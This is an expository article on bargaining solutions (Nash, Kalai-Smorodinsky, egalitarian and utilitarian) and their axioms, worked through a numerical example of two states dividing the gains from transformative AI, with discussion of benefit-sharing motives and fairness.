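# Bargaining solutions for dividing the gains from transformative AI

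## The bargaining problem, and what is to be divided

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties would all gain from some agreement but prefer different ones. For example, an employer and a trade union both lose from a strike, but a higher wage leaves less profit for the employer. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies which agreement such parties will reach, or should reach. Economists long held that the parties' preferences were not enough to determine the outcome, which also depended on bargaining ability, a concept nobody could define well. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived a single outcome from the parties' preferences and a few general conditions. Other theorists have since derived different outcomes by changing the conditions, so there are now several formal rules for dividing the gains from an agreement.

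Transformative AI, or AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, would pose an unusually large bargaining problem. Nations, firms and individuals could all gain from it, and they already disagree about who should get what. Whether any of the formal rules can justify a particular division depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what the gains are and why people think they should be shared.

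### Why the gains might be large, and who wants them shared

Nobody has a reliable figure for the total gains. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write that some economists expect a modest rise in growth, while others think governments should plan for AI that replaces human labour cheaply and sharply speeds up growth within a decade. International institutions differ about as widely. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), the World Bank has said AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in ten years, if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could make Sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade,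 under the right conditions. The two statements measure different things, but any rule for dividing the gains will probably have to work without an agreed total.

The reasons to expect an uneven distribution are more concrete. Running AI systems takes computing hardware and dependable internet access, which poorer countries have less of, and most of the leading AI firms are in the United States and China. Automation may also move income from workers to the owners of AI systems. Dennis and colleagues add that it could erode the advantage many low- and middle-income countries have in labour-intensive work, so a country could become poorer while the world as a whole grows richer. They also take seriously the possibility that the gains will be widely shared. Software spreads more easily than machinery, people in most countries can already use the main chatbots, and market forces might spread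 much of the gains without any agreement.

Calls to share the gains from AI go back at least to 2019, when *The Windfall Clause* proposed that AI firms commit extreme future profits to humanity in advance. Diplomats now make them too. At the United Nations in September 2026, as Dunya News reported, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, and the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries must not become mere users of technology designed elsewhere. Delegates at a Shanghai conference that July had warned of advanced computing concentrating in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). The leaders in AI make similar statements. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists broadly distributed benefits as its first principle, and Trump administration officials have favoured spreading American AI abroad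 to counter rivals' influence.

These actors want different things. Dennis and colleagues sort their motives into three:

- **Inclusive growth.** Sharing could speed development in poorer countries and cushion workers whose jobs AI takes over.
- **Technological self-determination.** Countries that depend on foreign AI for essential services have little influence over it, and the supplier can use that dependence to extract concessions. Sharing could help them build and regulate systems of their own.
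- **Geopolitical aims.** A leading state can offer access to AI in return for something it wants, such as adherence to safety standards, help in enforcing export controls, or a rival's decision not to race.

These motives can conflict. For example, a leading state might share its systems on condition that the recipient use only cloud services from the leading state's companies. This would serve the geopolitical aim but damage the recipient's self-determination.

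*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, defines benefit-sharing as fairly dividing what AI makes possible and what it earns, and opening access to both, as long as this can be done safely. It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The framework looks more like an exchange than a gift because non-proliferation also places obligations on the recipients.

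Others argue from right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, give five moral arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology:

- Some human rights, such as those to health and education, may depend on access to it.
- Sharing could do enormous good at small cost to the developers.
- Birthplace shapes people's prospects unfairly, and technology could offset that.
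- Every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world built up over centuries.
- The rules of the world economy are unjust, and technology is a powerful means of repair.

Their conclusion rules out an exclusive right to the benefits but does not fix anyone's share, and they accept that inventors and large contributors may deserve more than others. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) leaves a similar gap. It models when automation could finance transfers to the public, but notes that its equations do not determine who should receive the money. The possible claimants include workers, users, people whose data trained the systems, publicly funded researchers and affected communities in many countries. A bargaining solution, if one could be justified here, would specify each claimant's share.

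### Resources and values

"AI's gains" covers two quite different things to divide.

One thing to be divided is resources. Dennis and colleagues distinguish the inputs to AI development (computing power, data, skilled people, know-how), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds such as profits, equity or tax revenue. Any proceeds or chips that one country gets are unavailable to the others. But a second country can use a model without taking anything from the first except computing time, so disputes over access are more likely to be about price, security and who may be cut off.

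The other thing to be divided is the weight of each party's values inside a shared AI system. Suppose two countries jointly run a system that directs medical research, and each wants it to favour different diseases. The system follows one course of action, which serves each country's values to some degree, and more weight for one will usually mean less for the other. The same mathematics can describe this case. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), treats bargaining solutions as alternative ways to merge several agents' rewards into one objective. The no-deal outcome becomes the reward each agent would get if cooperation failed. A designer has to specify this reward, but in Garrido-Merchán's view usually leaves it implicit.

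A rule suited to dividing profit may not suit deciding how AI systems should behave. A state that gets less of the profit can accept a payment to make up for it, but it is much less clear what would compensate a community for an AI system that acts against its religious or political convictions.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate having a say in how AI is governed from having a claim to its material benefits. The blog post *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly distinguishes sharing power from sharing benefits, though it describes the distinction as fuzzy. Computing power, for example, is hard to classify because a country can use the same chips to run its hospitals or to train a rival model.

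### A worked example

State L leads in AI and wants to start a joint project worth 100 units of money. The project needs the consent of state P, perhaps because P makes an essential component. If the two states agree on how to split the 100 units, the project goes ahead; otherwise, neither gets anything.

The survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains how to turn such a situation into a formal problem. One lists the possible agreements, works out what happens if the parties don't agree, finds how strongly each party prefers each outcome, and plots the results. Kıbrıs's example is a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, and one version has the same numbers as the case of L and P.

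The third step requires *utility*, a number expressing how strongly a party prefers an outcome. Theorists measure it by the gambles the party would accept. Let *x* be L's share of the project, from 0 to 1. L's utility is simply *x*, and P's is the square root of its own share, √(1 − *x*). P is therefore indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for all 100 or nothing. The 25 units give it a utility of √0.25 = 0.5, and the coin toss gives it half of 1 plus half of 0, also 0.5. L would give up the same coin toss only for at least 50 certain units. Economists call P risk-averse and L risk-neutral. P might be a poorer state that cannot risk coming away with nothing.

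The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. Multiplying all of P's utilities by ten and adding three gives numbers that describe the same choices between gambles. We therefore cannot conclude from the numbers alone that P is happier than L, or that it gained more. Such a claim is an *interpersonal comparison*, which needs evidence or a moral judgement from outside the model.

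| Units to L | Units to P | L's utility | P's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The problem can be drawn as a graph with L's utility on the horizontal axis and P's on the vertical axis. Each way of splitting the full 100 units is a point on a curve that falls from (0, 1) to (1, 0), gently at first and then more and more steeply. The parties could also reach points below the curve by wasting part of the money or tossing a coin between two agreements. The *payoff set* contains every combination of utilities they could reach by agreement, which here means the curve and everything between it and the axes. The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities they get without a deal, here (0, 0). A party's *gain* is its utility from the deal minus its utility at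 the disagreement point, so here gains equal utilities.

Kıbrıs points out that either party can bring about the disagreement point alone, while any other outcome requires the consent of both.

An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no party can do better without another doing worse. A coin toss for the whole project is inefficient. It gives each state an expected utility of 0.5, while a certain 60–40 split in L's favour gives L 0.6 and P 0.63, so both prefer the split. But efficiency alone does not determine which division to choose. Any move along the curve helps one state at the other's expense, so every point on it is efficient, including the one at which L takes all 100 units.

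### Choosing a rule by its axioms

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome for each combination of payoff set and disagreement point. Since Nash, theorists have mostly defended such rules by general conditions, called *axioms*, rather than by their results in a few cases. They state the axioms that any acceptable rule should meet, then try to prove that exactly one rule meets them all. If the proof succeeds, anyone who rejects the rule has to reject at least one of the axioms.

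For example, if P were risk-neutral too, with utility 1 − *x*, the payoff set would be a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first axiom is efficiency. The second, symmetry, requires that the parties get equal utilities if swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. Swapping L and P leaves this triangle unchanged, so their utilities must be equal. Efficiency makes those utilities add up to 1, so each party gets 0.5, or 50 units. A third axiom, *scale invariance*, requires that changing the zero or unit of a party's utility not change the agreement. It extends the result to every triangle of this sort, whatever the lengths of its sides, because rescaling the two utilities can always make the sides equal.

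The argument fails once P's square root is restored. The point (0.75, 0.5) lies in the payoff set but its mirror image (0.5, 0.75) does not, and no change of units makes the set symmetrical. The symmetry axiom therefore does not determine the split between L and P. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, describes these three axioms as mostly undisputed and notes that they do not single out one solution, which is why so many exist. The theorist has to add at least one more condition, and most of the controversy is about which. The choice affects how many units each party gets. Garrido-Merchán works through the same square-root example and finds that Nash's solution gives the risk-neutral party about 67 of the 100 units, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the best-known alternative, gives it about 62.

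### Predicting a bargain and recommending one

A rule can serve as a forecast of what L and P will agree on, or as advice about what they should agree on. Nash uses language that fits both. He describes a solution as the satisfaction each party "should expect to get", and later calls the possible agreements "fair bargains". Kıbrıs takes Nash to have meant a prediction, but also presents the other reading, in which the rule serves as an arbitrator.

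The defence of an axiom depends on whether the solution is read as a forecast or a recommendation. In a forecast, efficiency means that rational negotiators will not settle for an agreement if another would make both better off. In a recommendation, it rests on the judgement that waste is bad. Nash justified symmetry by assuming that the two bargainers are equally skilled, and he also assumed that each knows the other's preferences fully. These assumptions are doubtful at best when a leading AI power bargains with a small state. An arbitrator can still keep symmetry on the ground that a party's label does not entitle it to a larger share.

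Forecasts, advice and claims about justice also need different evidence. If states regularly sign deals far from what a rule forecasts, the forecast is wrong. The rule can still be good advice, though L will ignore any recommendation that leaves it worse off than having no deal. Accurate forecasts don't show that a rule's outcomes are just, since they may only reflect which side had less to lose by walking away.

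The motives for benefit sharing divide in the same way. A leading state that trades access to its models for compliance with safety standards is bargaining in the strict sense, and a predictive model could fit the case because each side has something the other wants. The arguments from poverty, self-determination and human rights do not depend on the claimant having anything to withhold. A predictive model would leave out a country whose consent L does not need. An arbitrator could include that country, but would have to justify doing so on grounds other than the axioms, which take the list of parties as given.

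## Nash's solution: the largest product of gains

Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. For L and P, gains equal utilities, so the solution gives L the share *x* that maximises *x*·√(1 − *x*). The square of this product, *x*²(1 − *x*), peaks at the same *x* and is easier to differentiate. Its slope, 2*x* − 3*x*², is zero at *x* = 2/3, so L gets 66.7 units and P gets 33.3. Their utilities are 0.67 and 0.58, and the product is 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an even split and 0.375 for a 75–25 split.

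Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash derived the product rule from a set of axioms.

### The four axioms

Let *S* be the payoff set, *d* the disagreement point, and *F*(*S*, *d*) the outcome that a rule *F* picks. In the form that Kıbrıs gives them, the axioms are roughly these:

- Efficiency: *F*(*S*, *d*) is a Pareto-efficient point of *S*.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves *S* and *d* unchanged, then *F*₁(*S*, *d*) = *F*₂(*S*, *d*).
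- Scale invariance: if we replace each party's utility *u*ᵢ by *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ > 0, the chosen utilities change by the same formula.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if a smaller set *T* lies inside *S* and still contains *F*(*S*, *d*), then *F*(*T*, *d*) = *F*(*S*, *d*).

In 1950 Nash listed only three conditions on the bargain itself, because scale invariance already followed from his theory of utility. He also assumed that the payoff set is closed, bounded and convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. The set is convex if the parties can use a lottery to choose between any two agreements.

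### The proof

The proof has four steps, which the case of L and P can illustrate.

1. Measure utilities from the disagreement point, and choose the units so that the outcome with the largest product lies at (1, 1). For L and P, this means multiplying L's utility by 1.5 and P's by √3, or about 1.73. Scale invariance guarantees that the change of units does not affect the agreement.
2. Show that no point in the rescaled set has utilities adding up to more than 2. Suppose some point (*a*, *b*) did. By convexity, the whole line from (1, 1) to (*a*, *b*) would lie in the set. A small step of size *ε* along that line would give a product of 1 + *ε*(*a* + *b* − 2) + *ε*²(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1), which is greater than 1 when *ε* is small enough. But the largest product in the set is 1, so no such point exists.
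3. Draw a larger, symmetrical set around the payoff set, with one edge on the line where the utilities add up to 2. In this larger set, symmetry requires equal utilities and efficiency requires a point on that edge. The solution there has to be (1, 1).
4. Go back to the real payoff set. It lies inside the larger one and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is the solution here too.

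Converting back to the original scale gives L 66.7 units and P 33.3. The product rule satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

The larger set in step 3 contains outcomes that L and P could never reach. If we draw it as a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), each party could get as much as 2. In the real problem, the most L can get on the new scale is 1.5, and the most P can get is 1.73. L's maximum is therefore reduced by more than P's, but under the last axiom this difference must not affect the solution.

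### Barter and money

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own small items such as a book, a pen and a knife and value them differently. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades four of his things for three of Jack's. Bill then gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his, though the numbers are not comparable.

The solution changes if the parties can also pay each other and each values money linearly. If Nash's numbers were dollars, Bill and Jack would arrange the swap with the largest total gain, 18 dollars, in which Bill keeps his ball because he values it more than Jack does. A side payment would then leave each of them 9 dollars ahead. Nash notes that his solution always gives both bargainers the same money profit in this situation. Linear utility may be a fair approximation for two large firms sharing the revenue from a joint AI product, in which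 case the rule splits the surplus equally.

### Why the risk-averse party gets less

P gets only a third of the project because its utility curve flattens as its share grows. From an even split, moving one unit from P to L raises L's utility from 0.50 to 0.51, or 2%, and lowers P's from 0.707 to 0.700, or 1%, so the product grows. Further transfers keep raising the product until the percentage gain and loss are equal, which happens when L has 66.7 units and P has 33.3.

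In the theory, this flattening represents risk aversion. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, when agreements carry no risk, a party does better under Nash's solution as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The table shows the outcome for P, whose share is *s*, when L is risk-neutral.

| P's utility | Certain sum P would take instead of a coin toss for 100 units | Units to L | Units to P |
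|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| √*s* | 25 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| fourth root of *s* | 6.25 | 80 | 20 |

If L were as risk-averse as P, the split would be even again.

A plausible mechanism supports Nash's solution as a forecast. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) models two bargainers who each choose how tough to be. Toughness wins a larger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. In the simplest version, identical bargainers split the surplus equally and the talks fail half the time, though failure is rare in other versions. If one bargainer is more risk-averse, it gets less because it has more to fear from a collapse. A poor state might well settle for a low offer for this reason.

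The result depends on several assumptions. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that the agreed division involves no risk, so it is odd that attitudes to risk should affect it. They trace this to the standard theory of utility, which uses a single curve to represent both how much a party dislikes gambles and how quickly extra money loses its value to that party. Under an alternative theory that separates the two, greater risk aversion does not change the division between two risk-averse parties, and L and P would each get 50 units. Among parties that like risk, a party gains by becoming more cautious, which reverses the usual effect.

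Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, keep the standard theory and still find the result fragile. For any bargainer, they construct a second who is more averse to every gamble except those that could end in breakdown or a comparably bad deal. This second bargainer nonetheless gets better terms from every opponent. Under Nash's solution, aversion to very bad outcomes weakens a party, but caution about gambles among good outcomes does not.

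The agreement itself may also be risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider deals that could leave a party worse off than no deal. A risk-averse party then needs better terms before it will sign, so its caution can raise its share. Many AI agreements could carry this risk. For example, P might open its market to L's systems, lose part of its own industry and never receive the promised benefits. Models of the negotiation process give mixed results too. Osborne finds that a party can be hurt when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, and that a party may benefit from appearing more risk-averse than it is. That model has incomplete information, but *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* shows that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff even with complete information.

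### Whether the lower share is fair

Nash's solution may forecast the outcome correctly in many cases, but it is much harder to defend as a recommendation. P's utility curve is steep near zero because its first units pay for the things it needs most. That need makes P accept bad terms, and the rule gives it a smaller share as a result. In the rule's defence, P gets 58% of the utility it would have from the whole project with only a third of the money, while L gets 67% of the utility it would have from the whole. The product also falls to zero if either party gains nothing, so Nash's solution never leaves P with nothing.

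Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, rejects any ethical reading of Nash's solution. Ethical decisions require comparing utility between people, and scale invariance rules out such comparisons. In Binmore's view, the solution therefore has "no merit as an ethical concept" and only predicts what self-interested bargainers would do under certain ideal conditions.

Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, disagrees, using a weak test of fairness due to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. An outcome fails the test if another available outcome would give both parties more, either as it stands or after the parties swap places. Suppose for now that L's and P's utilities are comparable as they stand. An even split gives L 0.50 and P 0.71, while a 73–27 split gives L 0.73 and P 0.52. The even split fails because the 73–27 split gives more to both the better-off party (0.73 rather than 0.71) and the worse-off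 party (0.52 rather than 0.50), even though the even split looks fair in money terms.

An arbitrator usually does not know how the two scales compare, and so wants an outcome that passes the test under any comparison. Mariotti proves that, among scale-invariant rules, only Nash's solution always passes. An outcome that beat it after a swap would need a larger product of gains, but Nash's solution already has the largest. Any other outcome has a smaller product, so it fails the test under some choice of units. The proof does not use independence of irrelevant alternatives.

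This argument is good when the arbitrator knows nothing about how the parties' utilities compare. But Mariotti also writes that an arbitrator who did know should use the information. Few people would claim to know nothing about how much good a unit of money does in a very poor state compared with a very rich one. Even a rough judgement that it does more good in P would be a reason to give P more than 33.3 units. Nash's solution cannot take such a judgement into account, so I think the fairness argument is weakest in the case that matters most for sharing AI's gains.

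### Testing the axioms

Efficiency is the least disputed axiom, and the theory hardly depends on it. Binmore cites a theorem by Alvin Roth that replaces it with the weaker condition that each party gets more than it would without a deal. Together with scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, this condition implies an efficient outcome.

Symmetry is doubtful for parties as unequal as L and P. Dropping it gives the weighted form of the rule, in which one party's gain can count for more.

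Scale invariance makes the choice of utility units irrelevant, but it also prevents the division from responding to some real changes in value. Volij and Winter describe two people who divide 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to either of them. If the chips become worth two cents to one person, that person's utilities double, just as they would under a change of units, so the axiom requires the same division of chips as before. Similarly, if L and P divide hours on a computing cluster and each hour becomes twice as useful to P's hospitals, P gets no extra hours.

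Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn the most criticism. Suppose L and P have settled on 66.7–33.3, and a new treaty then forbids L to take more than 66.7 units of any joint project. The treaty rules out every outcome that L preferred to the agreed one, while P could still in principle get all 100 units. Nash's solution still gives L 66.7 units, which is now the most L can get. It seems reasonable for P to argue that L's claim is now weaker.

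R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa popularized objections to the axiom in 1957. The economist William Thomson, quoted in *Independence and Implementation* (2011), agrees that there is a convincing case against it, because the axiom discards seemingly relevant information about the shape of the payoff set. Nash's solution can even reduce a party's gain when that party's possibilities improve. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with a monotonicity condition.

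Nash offered two replies. The first is that if two rational parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they should be willing to agree in advance not to pursue certain other outcomes. That agreement shrinks the set without giving either party a reason to change the choice. The second, as Thomson reports it, is that negotiators rarely know exactly which agreements are possible, so a proposal only really competes with similar ones. The second reply works well if the treaty caps L's share at 90 units, since nobody was close to agreeing to give L more than that, but less well for a cap at 66.7, which removes the nearest alternatives on one side.

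Binmore defends the axiom as a property of certain negotiations. In one of Nash's models, both parties state their demands simultaneously, and each gets what it demanded if the two demands are compatible. If the parties are slightly uncertain about which demands are compatible, the stable outcome is close to Nash's solution. Removing options that neither party would have demanded doesn't change either party's best strategy, so the outcome stays the same.

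Hervé Moulin designed a different procedure, in which the parties first bid for the right to make a proposal, and it leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Binmore considers the procedure's rules unnatural and asks who would make the parties obey them. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which division a society could most easily sustain as a social norm. The answer can be Nash's solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on how the society deters people from taking more than their share. Whether the axiom is reasonable therefore depends on how the parties reach and enforce an agreement, and nobody has yet settled how states would enforce an agreement on AI.

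### Weights

The weighted Nash solution maximises (L's gain)^*w* × (P's gain)^(1 − *w*), where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution. If both parties value money linearly, each party's share of the money equals its weight, so a weight of 0.7 gives L 70 units. With P's square-root utility, P would need twice L's weight to get half the money.

Any efficient division that leaves both parties with some gain is the weighted solution for some *w*, so the formula can't be used to justify a particular division without an explanation of where the weights come from. They could be based on population, contribution or need, but the axioms don't determine which. The best-known explanation comes from models of the negotiation itself, in which the weights depend on the parties' patience.

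### Alternating offers and patience

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, one party proposes a division and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. The offers can go on forever, but both parties would rather have their money sooner. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* why the outcome is nonetheless unique. A party accepts any offer at least as good as what it could get by refusing and waiting for its own turn, so the proposer offers exactly that much. A threat has no effect if the party making it would not want to carry it out when the time came.

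Suppose L and P both value money linearly and make offers a year apart. The value of a future payment falls by 5% a year for L and by 10% for P, compounded continuously. Let *a* be L's share when L proposes, and *b* be P's share when P proposes. Each party's offer has to match what the other could get by waiting:

1 − *a* = e^(−0.10) × *b*

1 − *b* = e^(−0.05) × *a*

The solution is *a* = 0.683 and *b* = 0.350. L gets 68.3 units if it makes the opening offer and 65.0 if P does. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, and L's share approaches P's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is 0.10 / 0.15, or two thirds. L also got two thirds in the original example, but that was because of P's risk aversion, and the match is a coincidence. This limit is the weighted Nash solution, with each party's weight inversely proportional to its discount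 rate. If P also had square-root utility and discounted it at 10% a year, L would get 80 units.

The parties in this model agree on the first offer, so they never wait. Patience still matters because it determines what each could get by refusing. Binmore stresses that the weights do not measure bargaining skill, because the model assumes both parties play perfectly.

Parties may also hurry because they fear the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that either impatience or this fear leads to a Nash solution once the pressure to settle between one offer and the next becomes very small. When both motives are present, the 1989 survey gives each party a weight of 1 / (*λ* + *ρ*), where *λ* is the yearly rate at which talks break down and *ρ* is the party's discount rate. If talks between L and P break down at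 a rate of 10% a year and leave both with nothing, L's share falls from 66.7 to 57.1 units. At a rate of 50%, it falls to 52.2. Both parties face the same risk of collapse, so as that risk grows, their difference in patience matters less and their weights become nearly equal.

These predictions are sensitive to details. If each month of delay costs a party a fixed sum instead of a percentage, and L's cost is slightly lower than P's, L gets the entire project when it makes the first offer. With three parties, the model no longer has a unique outcome.

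### What patience means in a race

A state's or firm's patience in this sense depends mostly on how much it loses by waiting. A government that borrows cheaply and faces no election soon can wait, but one with hospitals short of electricity or expensive debt to repay probably can't. A start-up that will run out of money in a year is less patient than a rival with a profitable business to support it. Poor states are therefore likely to get less, both because they are risk-averse and because they are in a hurry. This may be an accurate forecast, but an arbitrator who adopted the same weights would give more to the parties that need the gains least urgently.

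A firm with a technological lead may still be impatient. Suppose what L can earn from the project shrinks as competitors catch up. If this raises L's effective discount rate to 20% while P's stays at 10%, L's share falls to one third. A leading firm might then accept modest terms to get a quick deal on chips or energy, while the supplier can wait. If P is one of those competitors, its prospects without a deal also improve during the talks, so a model with fixed discount rates and a fixed disagreement point no longer describes the negotiation.

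## Proportional gains, equal gains and the largest total

Under Nash's solution, a party can end up with less after the possibilities have improved for everyone. Suppose states L and P share an AI system that serves both their priorities to some degree. Each gets 0 without the system and at most 1 with it. The payoff set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), with L's utility first, and Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). An upgrade then allows the system to serve L fully and still give P 0.7, so the corners become (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.7). The new set contains all of the old one, but Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7) and P's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

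P loses because the upgrade reduces how much utility P must give up to raise L's. In the old system, raising L's utility above 0.75 lowered P's by three times what L gained. In the new one, it lowers P's by only 0.3 times what L gains. The best equal outcome is now 0.77 each, and moving from there to (1, 0.7) raises L's gain by 30% and lowers P's by 9%, so the product of their gains grows.

*A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* credits Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky with the general objection that P may lose even if the most P can get goes up for every level of utility that L might have.

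This matters for AI because the gains may keep growing long after the parties sign a deal. If they reapply Nash's solution after each advance, P may have a reason to withhold the component that the next upgrade needs. They could instead set permanent terms at the start, but they wouldn't know what later systems could do.

If L and P simply have more money to split, and neither values later units more than earlier ones, Nash's solution gives both of them more. At that solution, one more unit of money would raise each party's gain by the same percentage. That percentage falls as a party gets more money, so if all the new money went to L, shifting some of it to P would increase the product of their gains. P can lose only when the new possibilities favour one side in a way the parties cannot offset by sharing, as with a system design that suits L. Disputes over whose values a shared AI system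 serves are more likely to take this form than disputes over profits.

### Equal fractions of the best outcome

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms and showed that only one solution satisfies them. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the efficient outcome at which each party gets the same fraction of its maximum gain, which is the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. The point at which both parties would get their maximum gains is called the *ideal point*, and it is usually out of reach. The solution lies where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves the payoff set.

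In the shared system, the upgrade raises both states from 0.75 to 0.77. In the original 100-unit project, each state's maximum gain is 1, so the solution requires *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.618. L gets 61.8 units and P gets 38.2, and each has 62% of its maximum gain.

The theorem keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with *individual monotonicity*. This axiom requires that a party not lose when the payoff set grows, provided that the other party's maximum stays the same. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, gives a proof that needs the condition only for cases in which both maxima stay the same:

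1. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then some point (*k*, *k*) with equal coordinates.
2. Draw a smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*k*, *k*). It is symmetrical, so symmetry and efficiency make (*k*, *k*) its solution.
3. Expand this set to the real payoff set. The ideal point doesn't change, so by monotonicity each party must still get at least *k*.
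4. Since (*k*, *k*) is efficient in the real set, no other outcome there gives both parties at least *k*. The solution must be (*k*, *k*).

Nash's proof runs the other way, from a larger symmetrical set down to the real one.

The treaty that caps L's share at 66.7 units makes no difference under Nash's solution. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it lowers L's share from 61.8 units to 48.1, because it reduces the most L could hope for. A cap of 90 units also lowers L's share, to 58.2, although it is harder to see why that cap should matter.

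Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, follows Luce and Raiffa in defending this sensitivity on psychological grounds: the best outcome a negotiator can aspire to influences what it will accept. That may correctly predict how negotiators behave, but using it to recommend a division rewards a party for having higher aspirations. Suppose L and P can each get 1 at the same time, and L then finds an option that would give it 2 and P nothing. If they can also use lotteries between these two outcomes, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (1, 1) to (1.33, 0.67). P loses a third of its gain because of L's new option, whereas Nash's solution stays at (1, 1).

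Machine-learning researchers already use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to divide one model's accuracy among groups of people. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats a crude baseline prediction as the disagreement point and the best possible prediction for each group as that group's maximum. Its example predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. The possible improvement over the baseline was about ten times as large for non-white workers. An existing method, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best result, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline by 74% of theirs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave each group 57% of its possible improvement.

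The result is even only if each group's gain is measured against the best possible prediction for that group. If a model can predict little about a group because nobody collected good data on it, 57% of that group's maximum may be a very small improvement.

### Equal gains

The *egalitarian solution* is the best outcome at which all parties' gains are equal on a common scale of utility. On the scale used so far for L and P, it coincides with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because each party's maximum gain is 1. But if we double all of P's utilities, the Kalai-Smorodinsky division stays the same, while L's share under the egalitarian solution rises from 61.8 units to 82.8 because P now needs less money to match L's gain.

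Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, introduced the rule together with a family of variants in which the gains stand in some fixed ratio, such as two to one. In the version that Kıbrıs gives, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms:

- Weak efficiency: no other outcome is better for every party.
- Symmetry, as before.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to a party's utilities does not change the agreement.
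- *Strong monotonicity*: no party loses when the payoff set grows in any way at all.

The proof resembles Demuynck's. The best outcome with equal gains, (*e*, *e*), is the far corner of a square inside the payoff set. Symmetry and weak efficiency make (*e*, *e*) the solution for that square. When the square expands to the full payoff set, neither party may receive less than *e*, and no outcome in that set gives both more than *e*.

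Strong monotonicity is attractive for a technology whose uses nobody can list in advance, because no party would have a reason to block an improvement. For instance, when L gains a new option worth 2, the egalitarian solution stays at (1, 1). But this solution requires comparing gains across parties. No rule can meet scale invariance along with the other three axioms. Scale invariance includes translation invariance, so such a rule would have to be the egalitarian solution, which is not scale-invariant. A rule that always gave L everything would be scale-invariant and strongly monotonic, but it would fail symmetry.

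The rule equalises the parties' gains from the deal, regardless of how well off they were before. If L is rich and P is poor, equal gains leave the gap between them unchanged. Han and colleagues distinguish it from a Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which maximises the worst-off party's final utility.

### The largest total

The *utilitarian solution* is the outcome with the largest sum of utilities on a common scale. For L and P, *x* + √(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* = 0.75, so L gets 75 units and P gets 25. An extra unit adds more to P's utility than to L's until P has 25 units, and less after that.

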